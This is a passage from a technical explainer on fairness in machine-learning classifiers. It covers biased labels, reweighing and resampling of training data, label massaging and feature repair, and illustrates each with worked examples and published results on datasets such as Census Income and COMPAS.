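Blum and Stangl rejected equal selection rates as a remedy, but in their counterexample people are missing from the data. Half of each group is suitable, but half of the disadvantaged group's suitable members drop out of the data. Only a third of that group's remaining members are suitable, so a perfect classifier selects a third of them and half of the other group, which violates the constraint. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived the exact conditions under which equal selection rates work. When wrong labels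 are the only bias, their condition reduces to the inequality above, so equal selection rates work in exactly the same cases as equal opportunity. This makes sense because changing a label doesn't change anyone's features or group.

Changing the weights of the training records can also help. If the disadvantaged group's suitable members get enough extra weight to make the base rates match, the learner recovers from either missing suitable members or wrong labels, but it may not recover from a combination of biases. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 200 suitable and 600 unsuitable members, and the base rate in the other group is also 25%. Two thirds of the unsuitable members drop out, and half of the suitable ones get the wrong label. That leaves 400 people, of whom 100 are labeled "suitable", which is again 25%. Because the base rates already match, the weights don't change and the wrong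 labels go uncorrected. Equal base rates in the records therefore don't prove that the labels are fair.

These results assume unlimited data and labelling errors that affect suitable people regardless of their features. Sharma and Deshpande allow the noise in the true labels to vary from person to person, up to a limit, but in their main model the biased labelling is still random among suitable people. A recruiter who underrates only applicants without degrees would not fit that model.

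### Experiments with two sets of labels

Testing any of this requires two labels per person, a biased one for training and a better one for scoring. Real datasets seldom have both, so Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated them in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated data modelled on COMPAS, made the true labels independent of the protected attribute, and then corrupted some labels. They trained a series of classifiers that differed only in how strongly they enforced equal selection rates. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the true ones.

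Wick and colleagues also used unlabelled data in training. They added a penalty to the training objective equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities in that data. This improved both fairness and accuracy on the true labels. It also overcame selection bias in the training set, which the other fairness methods they tested did not.

The simulation assumes that the groups are truly equal. Wick and colleagues say that their conclusions don't apply where this is false, and that enforcing fairness could then reduce accuracy. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper, and according to its review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers liked the ideas but found the experimental validation lacking.

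Lenders and Calders (2022) present a dataset closer to real life in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*. They started with data on 856 secondary school students, including whether each had passed an exam, and asked people to guess the results from descriptions of the students. The experimenters had primed the participants, whose guesses were biased against boys. The dataset therefore includes both a biased guess and the actual result for every student.

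In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained classifiers on the guesses using several fairness methods, each at different strengths and on five random splits of the data. They found the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when they scored the classifiers on the guesses, but accuracy rose with fairness when they scored them on the exam results. The methods that looked best on the guesses did worse on the exam results, so comparing methods on biased labels can lead to choosing the wrong one.

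*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a similar reversal on the same students. Its method requires the user to write a small program describing how the labels became biased. The method had a higher F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, than the fairness methods it was compared with when scored on the exam results, but those methods wrongly appeared better when scored on the biased guesses. It still fell short of the best achievable result, probably because the participants had other biases that the program left out.

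This is good evidence that the reversal can happen with real human judgements, but little evidence of how often it does, because it all comes from one small dataset in which the experimenters deliberately produced the bias. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that exam results may also be somewhat biased.

### Why some researchers keep the recorded labels

Kamiran and Calders knew that their labels might be biased, and admitted that insisting on high accuracy is debatable if they are. They still measured accuracy against the recorded labels, because any alternative requires an assumption about who was mislabelled, and an evaluation based on such an assumption will favour the methods that share it.

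This is a serious objection to the simulation by Wick and colleagues, where the true labels satisfy the condition that the fairness methods enforce. Wick and colleagues reply that the result was not guaranteed, because a classifier that decides at random is fair but inaccurate. They also accuse researchers of inconsistency for citing label bias as the reason to build fair classifiers and then ignoring it when they measure accuracy. Both sides have a point. The school dataset avoids the objection because the exam results came from outside the experiment, but most organisations have no comparable data.

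Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that accuracy should be measured against ideal data. They assume the labels are correct but the features describe one group less well. In their example, suitable people in both groups average 4 on an exam, while unsuitable people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and half of each group is suitable. The best pass mark is 2 for the advantaged group, with an error rate of 2.3%, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with an error rate of 6.7%.

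Lowering the second pass mark to 2 equalises the true positive rates but raises the disadvantaged group's error rate to 9.1%. If that group's unsuitable members had averaged 0, 2 would have been the best pass mark for both groups and there would have been no trade-off. Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions always exist in their setting. The result is less useful as evidence about a particular dataset because it holds whether or not the exam was unfair. They also note that the ideal distributions are not unique without further assumptions.

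Could the records themselves reveal which explanation is right? Favier and colleagues provide a partial test. Suppose the true base rates are equal and the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. For each group, the true base rate must then lie between

1 − (share labelled unsuitable) / (highest such share for any combination of features)

and

(share labelled suitable) / (highest such share for any combination of features).

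If the two groups' ranges of possible true base rates don't overlap, random label errors cannot explain the difference between the groups. In one of the paper's examples, men with doctorates are always accepted and men with bachelor's degrees are always rejected, which fixes the men's true base rate at 71%. The women's range is 27% to 41%, so the two don't overlap.

In the 200-applicant example, the ranges are 43% to 75% for group A and 22% to 50% for group B. These overlap between 43% and 50%, so random errors could have produced the records, but only if they favoured group A as well as harming group B. If the true base rate were 50% in both groups, for instance, the recruiter would have rejected a fifth of group B's suitable applicants and approved at least a fifth of group A's unsuitable ones.

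But if the recruiter misjudged 20 group B applicants without degrees, the true base rate is 60%, which is outside the overlap. The test excludes this case because it assumes that errors don't depend on features. If people may be missing from the records, equal base rates are compatible with any data. The test can rule out a specific explanation, but choosing among the rest requires information from outside the records.

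### Checks a practitioner can make

The most direct check is to have new assessors judge a sample of the cases again, without seeing the names or the original verdicts. An organisation can draw the sample at random from every combination of group and label, because the original assessors may have been too lenient as well as too harsh. New assessors can share the old ones' prejudices, so it is better to compare the labels with an objective outcome where one exists. The problem in the health-care example emerged from comparing costs with measures of how sick the patients were.

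Relabelling a whole archive is seldom possible. *FAIRLABEL* (2023), which proposes an algorithm for correcting biased labels, points out that the detailed information behind old loan and job decisions is often gone. Auditing recent cases is more realistic. It also helps to check what the label measures. Wick and colleagues note that the COMPAS labels cover only two years and treat anyone who was not caught as not having reoffended.

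If outcomes are missing, the organisation can collect some by accepting a few randomly chosen people whom it would normally reject and recording how they do. Suppose the employer hires ten group B applicants without degrees. If the recruiter's verdicts are right, about two of the ten will prove suitable, compared with about five if the recruiter misjudged 20 people. Ten is a small sample, so the employer may need to repeat the trial before relying on the result. Random acceptance may be unacceptable where a mistake could cause serious harm, as in decisions about bail.

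Gathering more information about each applicant can help when the features are the problem. Dutta and colleagues show that a new feature makes suitable and unsuitable people easier to tell apart only if it adds information about suitability that the existing features lack. In their exam example, the disadvantaged group's suitable members average 2 on a second test and its unsuitable members average 1. Adding that test would lower the group's error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%. They suggest collecting the extra information from everyone, so that the disadvantaged group doesn't face additional hurdles.

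An organisation that can do none of this can still test how much its conclusions depend on the labels. Let ε₁ be the share of suitable people with the wrong label and ε₀ the share of unsuitable people with the wrong label. For errors of this kind, Sharma and Deshpande give a formula for the recorded chance of being suitable, which rearranges to

true chance = (recorded chance − ε₀) / (1 − ε₀ − ε₁).

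Group B applicants without degrees have a recorded chance of 22.9%. If the recruiter never approved an unsuitable one, their true chance reaches 50% when ε₁ is about 54%, and from that point selecting more of them no longer lowers accuracy. The employer can repeat the calculation for a range of error rates:

| Applicants misjudged | ε₁ | Degree rule | Equal rates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.0% | 68.9% | −8.1 |
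| 5 | 24% | 74.5% | 68.5% | −6.0 |
| 10 | 38% | 72.0% | 68.1% | −3.9 |
| 15 | 48% | 69.5% | 67.8% | −1.7 |
| 20 | 56% | 67.0% | 67.4% | +0.4 |

Equal selection rates would improve accuracy only if the recruiter had missed more than half of the suitable people in this group, which is a lot to assume without an audit. Ten wrongly rejected applicants would be enough to halve the accuracy loss. If the recruiter had instead wrongly approved 6 of the 16 people with favourable verdicts, the loss would be 10.7 points.

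The same approach can test a fairness method before anyone relies on it. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) take real datasets with little discrimination, treat them as fair, and add known amounts of label or selection bias. They can then train models on the biased version and evaluate them on the original. An organisation with labels it trusts, even from a different office or period, could run the same test by adding the kinds of error it suspects in its own records.

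## Reweighing and resampling the training data

An organisation that has checked its labels and decided to keep them can still change how much each record counts by reweighing the data, which gives some records more weight than others. Resampling produces a similar effect by duplicating, removing or synthesising records. Both methods usually aim to make group and label independent in the training data, which means that the two groups have the same base rate.

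### Reweighing

Two groups and two labels divide the records into four cells, such as accepted women and rejected men. Kamiran and Calders give every record in a cell the same weight:

weight = (group's share of all records × label's share of all records) / cell's share of all records.

The numerator is the share the cell would have if group and label were independent. A cell that falls short of this share gets a weight above 1, and a cell that exceeds it gets a weight below 1. These are the weights for their ten job applicants:

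| Cell | Records | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

Accepted applicants now account for 60% of the weight in each sex, so the parity gap in the training data drops from 40 points to zero. The total weight is still 10, each sex still has half of it, and the overall acceptance rate is still 60%.

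A decision tree can add up the weights wherever it would normally count records. A learner that minimises total error multiplies each record's error by its weight, so in this example misclassifying an accepted woman adds twice as much to the total as misclassifying an accepted man.

The weights change how likely someone has to be to have a favourable label before the classifier selects them. Suppose a group's favourable records have weight w₊, its unfavourable records have weight w₋, and a member of the group has a chance η of a favourable label. Selecting that person is correct for an expected weight of w₊η, and rejecting them is correct for w₋(1 − η). The most accurate rule on the weighted data therefore selects anyone for whom

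η > w₋ / (w₊ + w₋).

In the 200-applicant example, reweighing gives a weight of 0.83 to group A's suitable members and group B's unsuitable members, and 1.25 to everyone else. This lowers the threshold from 50% to 40% for group B and raises it to 60% for group A. No predictions change, because no applicant's chance of being suitable lies between the old and new thresholds. But in the version with an interview score, the 20 borderline applicants from group B have a 45% chance, so a classifier that can use group membership would now select them. That raises the disparate impact ratio to 0.83 and lowers accuracy by one point, to 76%.

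The shift is larger on Census Income, where a high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.2 and a high-earning man about 0.8. The thresholds become roughly 28% for women and 58% for men. A classifier that doesn't use sex as an input can only approximate them.

### Uniform and preferential sampling

Some learning algorithms don't accept weights, so Kamiran and Calders also convert the weights into numbers of records. In their example of 40 records, the disadvantaged group has 8 favourable and 12 unfavourable labels, and the advantaged group has 12 favourable and 8 unfavourable. If labels were independent of group, each combination of group and label would have 10 records.

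Uniform sampling draws 10 records at random from each cell, giving every record in the cell the same chance of being drawn. It draws with replacement, so it can draw the same record more than once.

Preferential sampling chooses the records deliberately:

1. Train a ranker, which is a model that scores each record by its chance of having a favourable label.
2. Sort the two favourable cells from the lowest score upwards and the two unfavourable cells from the highest score downwards. The records closest to the decision boundary should then come first.
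3. Shrink the cells that are too large by removing records from the top of the list. Here, that means the disadvantaged group's two highest-scoring unfavourable records and the advantaged group's two lowest-scoring favourable ones.
4. Enlarge the cells that are too small by duplicating records from the top of the list. Here, that means the disadvantaged group's two lowest-scoring favourable records and the advantaged group's two highest-scoring unfavourable ones. Each duplicated record then moves to the bottom of the list with its copy, so that the next duplicate comes from a different record.

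Kamiran and Calders focus on the boundary because they expect discrimination to affect close decisions most. A prejudiced recruiter may still hire an outstanding woman and reject a hopeless man, but is more likely to favour a man over a woman when they are about equally qualified. Another reason to focus on the boundary is that a few extra copies of a borderline candidate may change the prediction for her, while extra copies of an outstanding candidate won't.

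### Results on Census Income

Kamiran and Calders tested reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling and two versions of massaging, which changes labels instead. They combined each method with five learners: a decision tree, naive Bayes, and three nearest-neighbour classifiers that use the 1, 3 or 7 most similar records. They left all the learners at their default settings.

Kamiran and Calders used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, preprocessed nine, trained a classifier on those nine and tested it on the untouched tenth. They repeated this until every part had served as the test data. Dividing the data before preprocessing it is especially important for resampling. If they had duplicated records first, copies of the same record could have appeared in both the training and test data, which would have inflated the measured accuracy.

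With a decision tree that could use sex when making predictions, preferential sampling cut the parity gap from 16.48% to 3.32% and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%, a loss of 1.75 points. Random changes would have lost an estimated 3.1 points, or 4.2 with the number of selections held constant. A classifier that ignores the features and labels everyone a low earner is 76.3% accurate, so the tree lost a little under a fifth of its advantage over that baseline.

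With a nearest-neighbour classifier that used seven neighbours, the gap fell from 17.93% before preprocessing to 0.11% after preferential sampling, even though the classifier could not use sex when making predictions.

Preferential sampling and massaging generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity gap, while reweighing and uniform sampling did noticeably worse. This is probably because reweighing gives the same extra weight to everyone in a cell, including people the classifier would have selected anyway. Preferential sampling did particularly well with decision trees, which are unstable, meaning that a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree.

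### Lost records and repeated noise

Some of the lost accuracy comes from reversing decisions that were probably right, which is hard to avoid. But resampling can also make the classifier worse at predicting for both groups.

Sampling with replacement discards information. Drawing 10 records from a cell of 12 yields about 7 different records on average, and drawing 10 from a cell of 8 yields about 6. The new dataset has 40 records but includes only about 26 of the original 40. Preferential sampling keeps 36, because it removes only four.

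Reweighing keeps all the records, but unequal weights make the data somewhat less informative. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the 200-applicant example it is 192, so the loss is small.

The loss can be larger when a cell has few records. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of ten candidates for promotion in a fire department. Only one of the three Hispanic candidates is promoted, and that person's record gets a weight of 1.8. It therefore has 18% of the total weight, and an error in its label would count almost twice as much as it would without reweighing.

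Noise is a particular problem for preferential sampling. Sorting by score puts the records closest to the boundary first only if the ranker gives favourable records high scores and unfavourable records low ones. Otherwise, the records whose scores conflict most with their labels come first. In the interview-score version of the 200-applicant example, preferential sampling would duplicate ten suitable applicants from group B, starting with seven who had no degree and a weak interview, because they have the lowest scores. It would also remove all six group B applicants who had degrees but were labelled "unsuitable".

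Whether this helps depends on why those records are unusual. If the recruiter rejected the six because of their group, removing their records corrects the data. If they were unsuitable, the classifier loses evidence that people with degrees can be unsuitable, and overestimates their suitability.

### Synthetic records and equal cells

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new records instead of copying old ones. It interpolates between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours. For instance, it might use the records of two suitable applicants aged 30 and 34 to create a third aged 32.

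Fair-SMOTE adapts this to the four cells by enlarging every cell to the size of the largest and then dropping ambiguous records. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling* (Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, 2026) explains that Fair-SMOTE generates each new record by picking a parent record at random and combining it with its near neighbours in the same cell. It changes all the features by the same factor to preserve the relationships between them, and it has separate rules for numeric, categorical and yes/no features.

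Equal cells also make group and label independent, but in addition they give the two groups the same size and set both base rates to 50%. This makes no difference in the 40-record example, where the groups are already equally large and half of the labels are favourable. The difference is large on Census Income, which has about 1,800 high-earning women and 22,700 low-earning men. Independence alone requires the equivalent of about 3,900 high-earning women, while equal cells require 22,700, or nearly twelve synthetic high-earning women for every real one. Equal cells also raise the overall share of high earners from 24% to 50%, so a classifier trained on the new data will tend to label too many people as high earners.

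Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues compared the two targets on ten datasets, using the Fair-SMOTE generator for both. The table shows their median results for logistic regression on Census Income, with race as the protected attribute. Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the balanced error rate.

| Target | Parent records | Ratio | Parity gap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
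| No change | – | 0.41 | 9 points | 82% | 68% |
| Independence | Random | 0.73 | 4 points | 82% | 68% |
| Independence | Near boundary | 1.21 | −3 points | 82% | 68% |
| Equal cells | Random | 0.79 | 8 points | 77% | 76% |

Equal cells nearly doubled the disparate impact ratio but hardly changed the parity gap. These figures imply that the selection rate rose from about 15% to about 38% in one group and from about 6% to about 30% in the other. The ratio improved mainly because the classifier selected far more people from both groups. That may be acceptable for a screening test, but it would not help an employer with a fixed number of places.

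Accuracy fell by five points, while balanced accuracy rose by eight. The new classifier finds many more of the high earners but also produces many more false positives. Reporting only one of these measures gives a misleading account of the effect of equal cells.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a method that gives the four cells equal total weight without creating any records. On Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute and a neural network as the classifier, the method lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 80.3% and widened the parity gap slightly, from 19.3 to 20.2 points. However, it almost eliminated the 11.3-point difference in false positive rates. Weighting the cells equally may therefore suit an organisation that wants equalised odds better than one that wants equal selection rates.

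Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues also tried enlarging only the disadvantaged group's favourable cell until the base rates match. In the 200-applicant example, this means adding 50 suitable applicants to group B, which raises its base rate to 60%. On Census Income, with randomly chosen parents, the method raised the ratio to 0.80 and left accuracy at 82%.

Synthetic records may not resemble real people, especially when there are many features. Interpolating between two plausible applicants can produce an implausible one, and a classifier may then learn patterns that exist only in the synthetic data.

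### Choosing the target rate

In the race comparison above, aiming for independence left the ratio at 0.73 with one way of choosing parents and pushed it to 1.21 with another. Equal base rates in the training data are therefore not always the right target if the aim is equal selection rates. González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising fairness through parametrised data sampling*, make the target adjustable. Their method, PARDS, has a parameter d that sets the base rate of each group in the training data:

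advantaged group's target = midpoint of the two base rates + d × half the gap

disadvantaged group's target = midpoint of the two base rates − d × half the gap.

Setting d = 1 leaves the data unchanged, d = 0 makes the base rates equal, and d = −1 swaps the two groups' base rates. In the 200-applicant example, d = 0.5 gives target base rates of 55% for group A and 45% for group B.

Several methods can reach the targets. With d = 0, undersampling removes 20 suitable people from group A and 20 unsuitable people from group B, which leaves 160 records. Oversampling duplicates 20 unsuitable people from group A and 20 suitable people from group B, which brings the total to 240. SMOTE enlarges the same two cells with synthetic records, and preferential sampling changes all four cells.

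To find the best d, the program trains classifiers with different values and checks each one on a part of the training data that it has held back. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next value to try on the basis of the results so far. González Zelaya (2022), in *Fairness-Aware Data Preprocessing for Classification Tasks*, reports averages over 100 random splits of Census Income, with logistic regression and equal selection rates as the goal:

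| Sampling | Best d | Ratio | Accuracy | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.295 | 85.0% | 59.0% |
| Undersampling | −0.58 | 1.008 | 83.2% | 43.0% |
| Oversampling | −0.61 | 1.005 | 83.1% | 42.5% |
| SMOTE | −0.82 | 0.966 | 83.3% | 49.3% |
| Preferential | 0.18 | 1.023 | 83.1% | 48.2% |

Three of the four methods equalized the classifier's selection rates for women and men only when d was strongly negative. With undersampling, about 26% of the women and 15% of the men in the training data had to be high earners. Preferential sampling could equalize the rates while leaving men with a slightly higher base rate, because changes near the decision boundary affect the predictions more.

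Accuracy fell by less than two points in every row, but the true positive rate fell by 10 to 17 points. With undersampling, the precision figures imply that the classifier selected about 30% fewer people than before. It equalised the rates partly by rejecting high earners it used to select. This barely lowers accuracy because only about a quarter of the people in the data are high earners.

Undersampling does save time. Removing records and then training took 35% less time than training on the full dataset, while SMOTE took about eight times as long as training without any correction.

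If the features separate the two labels perfectly, resampling has little effect, because a rule that makes no mistakes is still the best rule however often each record appears. González Zelaya confirmed this on artificial data, where resampling stopped working as the classes moved apart and adding random label errors made it work again.

Correcting for one protected attribute can also fail to help groups that are disadvantaged on others. When González Zelaya corrected Census Income for sex alone, the selection rates of other disadvantaged groups, such as non-white people and people under 35, stayed about the same or fell. González Zelaya also combined sex, age group, race and country group into a single attribute, by adding up how far the base rates of each person's four groups lay above or below the average. People with a positive total counted as advantaged and everyone else as disadvantaged.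 Resampling on this combined attribute raised the selection rates of all the disadvantaged groups at similar speeds.

The target distribution can also account for label balance. In fraud detection, where the label and the protected attribute are both heavily imbalanced, Karagoz (2025) searches for the most suitable distribution of both and judges the candidates on both fairness and accuracy.

### Weights found by search

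Reweighing calculates its four weights from the cell counts alone. Saini and colleagues search for better ones with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate solution is a list of weights between 0 and 2, one for each cell. For each candidate, the algorithm trains a random forest (a classifier made up of many decision trees) with those weights and measures its accuracy and fairness by cross-validation. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures, combines and randomly changes their weights to make new candidates, and repeats this for 50 generations. With 20 candidates per generation, this comes to about 1,000 evaluations.

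One study compared evolved weights with ordinary reweighing and with no weighting on eleven datasets, which either had 303 to 6,172 records or came from medical screening. For each method, it calculated the area covered by the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both accuracy and fairness. A larger area means better or more varied combinations of the two. The evolved weights covered a significantly larger area than both alternatives on ten of the eleven datasets when fairness meant equal selection rates, but on only two when it meant similar false negative rates across groups.

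This comparison somewhat favours the search. The evolved weights differ between candidates, so the candidates spread out along the frontier, whereas the 1,000 runs of ordinary reweighing all use the same weights and differ only in their random seeds. Saini and colleagues also drew the frontiers from scores on the test data. Someone choosing weights in practice would have to pick one candidate before seeing those scores, and might not pick the best.

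The search can also narrow the gap in selection rates in undesirable ways. Saini and colleagues give an example with two people in group A and four in group B. At first the classifier rejects both people in group A and selects three from group B, and four of its six predictions are correct. After reweighing, it selects only one person from group B and still rejects both people in group A. The gap falls from 75 to 25 percentage points and four predictions are still correct, but one of the people no longer selected from group B was qualified.

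### Weights based on influence

The four-cell methods treat all records in a cell alike. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how each training record affects the classifier's errors in each group. They use influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one record had slightly less weight. The approximation uses the slope and curvature of the model's error, so they don't have to retrain the model for each record.

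Their main version, IFFair-Diverse, identifies the records that contribute to the disparity and lowers their weights by different amounts, to zero if necessary. It looks for the smallest total reduction that meets a fairness target without exceeding a limit on the damage to overall performance, and then trains the model again. These are the results for a neural network on seven datasets:

| Dataset | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
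|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.7 | −0.6 | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| German credit | 13.5 | 4.0 | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Law school | 3.9 | 2.9 | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Census Income | 19.3 | 17.3 | 84.2% | 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 16.0 | 8.4 | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Communities and Crimes | 43.2 | 38.2 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Medical expenditure | 11.6 | 7.1 | 85.2% | 85.2% |

Accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points, but several of the gaps remained large. On Census Income the method removed only two points of a 19-point gap, so its tiny loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall if the gap were closed. The result on COMPAS is more impressive, since the gap almost halved while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The three-point gain on German credit may be partly luck, because that dataset has only 1,000 records.

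Weights that balance the predictions on the training data may also work less well on new people. In *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that giving every record in a cell the same weight leaves many records close to the decision boundary, where a small difference between the training data and new data can reverse a prediction. Their method gives records near the boundary more weight than others in the same group. It also recalculates the group weights during training with Kamiran and Calders's ratio of expected to observed shares, using the classifier's current predictions instead of the recorded labels.

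## Changing labels or features instead

Reweighing and resampling change how much each record counts, but they leave real records unedited. Other preprocessing methods edit the labels, the features or both. Massaging switches some labels, and feature repair adjusts the features. Optimised preprocessing can change both, and learned fair representations replace the features with new ones.

### Massaging

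Kamiran and Calders switch labels in pairs. Whenever a member of the disadvantaged group gets a favourable label, a member of the advantaged group loses one, so the overall share of favourable labels stays the same. With groups of m and k people, each pair narrows the gap between the base rates by 1/m + 1/k. Closing the gap therefore takes

number of pairs = gap between the base rates × m × k / (m + k),

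rounded up if necessary. Kamiran and Calders's ten job applicants, with five people of each sex and a 40-point gap, need 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 pair.

Massaging uses a ranker to choose which records to change, as preferential sampling does. It relabels the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted and the lowest-scoring accepted members of the advantaged group as rejected. Among the ten applicants, the highest-scoring rejected woman has a score of 40% and the lowest-scoring accepted man has 69%. Switching their labels leaves three accepted applicants of each sex.

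On Census Income, the formula requires changing the labels in about 2,100 pairs, or 8.6% of all labels. No method can balance the labels with fewer changes while keeping the overall share of positive labels fixed.

Balanced labels don't guarantee a balanced classifier, as the 200-applicant example shows. Massaging has to change ten pairs of labels there. Among group B's unsuitable applicants, the six with degrees have the highest scores, so massaging promotes them and four of the 54 without degrees. In group A it demotes ten of the 12 suitable applicants without degrees. Half of each group now has a favourable label. But the degree rule matches 83% of the new labels, compared with 77% of the old ones, so a learning algorithm is even more likely to choose it. The rule still selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

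Massaging works better when some applicants are close to the boundary. In the version with an interview score, the four promotions that don't go to degree holders go to borderline applicants, raising the number of favourable labels among the 20 borderline applicants from nine to 13. A classifier that can use group membership would select all 20, as it did after reweighing.

If the original labels were biased, massaging might also correct some of them, but only if the ranker places the misjudged applicants near the top. Suppose again that the recruiter misjudged 20 group B applicants without degrees. Six of the ten promotions go to people with degrees, whom the recruiter judged correctly. The other four, if chosen at random from the 54, would include only one or two of the misjudged applicants on average, and all ten demotions would be new errors.

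How much the switched labels change the predictions depends on the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders massaged the Census Income data and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers with between 1 and 19 neighbours. Both the parity gap and accuracy rose with the number of neighbours. A single switched label can decide a new person's prediction when the classifier uses one neighbour, but the other neighbours can outvote it when the classifier uses 19. They suggest an unstable learner if a small gap is the priority and a stable one if accuracy is.

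Massaging makes the fewest changes that balance the totals, so people with similar qualifications can end up with different labels. A method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini instead looks for people who were treated differently from similar people in the other group, and keeps relabelling until the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders think the result is probably more desirable legally, but it is unclear whether a classifier trained on it would be free of discrimination.

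### Repairing the features

Feldman and colleagues keep the labels and change the features so that nobody can tell a person's group from a feature. They replace each value with the value at the same rank in a distribution shared by all groups.

Take a test score. The repair has three steps:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group that scores no higher.
2. Look up the score at that rank in every group, and take the median of those scores. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
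3. Give the person that median score.

Doing this at every rank produces the "median distribution", which every group's scores then follow. Feldman and colleagues prove that, if each group counts equally, no other shared distribution requires less total change to the scores.

The repair preserves rank within each group but can change the order of people from different groups. Feldman and colleagues use invented SAT scores, in which women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 475 + 2 × 75 = 625. (They place both at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is nearer the 98th.) A woman with 700 receives 587.5, which puts her behind the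 man with 500.

A full repair may lower accuracy too much, so Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial one, with a setting λ between 0 and 1:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × fully repaired score.

Half repair moves each score halfway to its fully repaired value. The last two rows of the table give the share of each group that would reach a pass mark of 500.

| | Original | Half repair | Full repair |
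|---|---|---|---|
| Man with 500 | 500 | 562.5 | 625 |
| Woman with 750 | 750 | 687.5 | 625 |
| Men who pass | 2% | 16% | 37% |
| Women who pass | 69% | 56% | 37% |

The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.03 to 0.29 at half repair and reaches 0.8 only when λ is about 0.9. A classifier trained on the repaired scores might use a different pass mark, so the relation between λ and the ratio has to be measured.

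The repaired scores can predict better or worse than the originals, depending on why men's and women's scores differed. If men with 500 are as able as women with 750, perhaps because the test favours women, the repair makes the scores more informative. If people with the same score are equally able whatever their sex, the repair removes useful information.

University admissions have used a similar idea. Feldman and colleagues cite the Texas law that admits the top ten percent of every high school class in the state to the University of Texas. Admission depends on a student's rank within their school, and school correlates with race.

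### Repairing the degree feature

An applicant's value for a yes-or-no feature, such as having a degree, can't be moved partway. In the 200-applicant example, the employer can instead change some entries at random until the same share of each group has a recorded degree. The target is 45%, the midpoint between group A's 60% and group B's 30%. To reach it, the employer deletes the recorded degrees of 15 of the 60 group A applicants who have one and adds degrees to the records of 15 of the 70 group B applicants who don't.

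About 70% of the people with a recorded degree are now suitable, compared with 33% of the others, so the most accurate rule is still to select everyone with a recorded degree. It selects 45% of each group. Each deleted degree costs 0.6 correct decisions on average and each added one costs 0.54, so the total loss is 17.1 correct decisions out of 200, and accuracy falls from 77% to 68.4%. Partial repair makes proportionally fewer changes:

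| Repair setting λ | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 37.5% | 0.71 | 72.7% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 71.3% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 1.00 | 68.4% |

The repair achieves this result by using group membership. A group-blind classifier trained on the original data could equalise the selection rates in this example only by ignoring degrees, which left it with an accuracy of 50%. The classifier here is also group-blind, since it sees only the repaired column, but the employer has to know new applicants' groups to repair their data too. If the classifier receives their real degrees instead, it goes back to selecting 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

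Feature repair must therefore remove the degree from each new group A applicant who has one with a probability of one in four, and add a degree to each new group B applicant without one with a probability of about one in five. This uses the protected attribute before the classifier runs instead of in the classifier itself, which may not satisfy a law that forbids treating applicants differently by group. Massaging and reweighing don't have this problem, because they change only the training data.

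### Checking whether the repair is sufficient

Feldman and colleagues' test for possible disparate impact, which tries to predict group membership from the features, can also show when a repair has gone far enough. After full repair of the degree feature, the prediction has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as chance. After partial repair at λ = 0.67, the error rate is 45%. Group B's selection rate is 40%, so the test's threshold is 1/2 − 0.40/8 = 45%, which puts the repaired data exactly at the limit of the four-fifths rule.

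In practice, the organisation has to train the guesser. Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the groups in feature space, and weight its errors so that both groups count equally. When the disadvantaged group's true selection rate is uncertain, they recommend using the lowest plausible rate because that makes the test stricter.

The test requires no access to the classifier that makes the decisions, so an outside auditor could run it on a company's data even if the company keeps its algorithm secret. But a weak guesser may miss a combination of features that reveals the group, so the test could wrongly clear the data.

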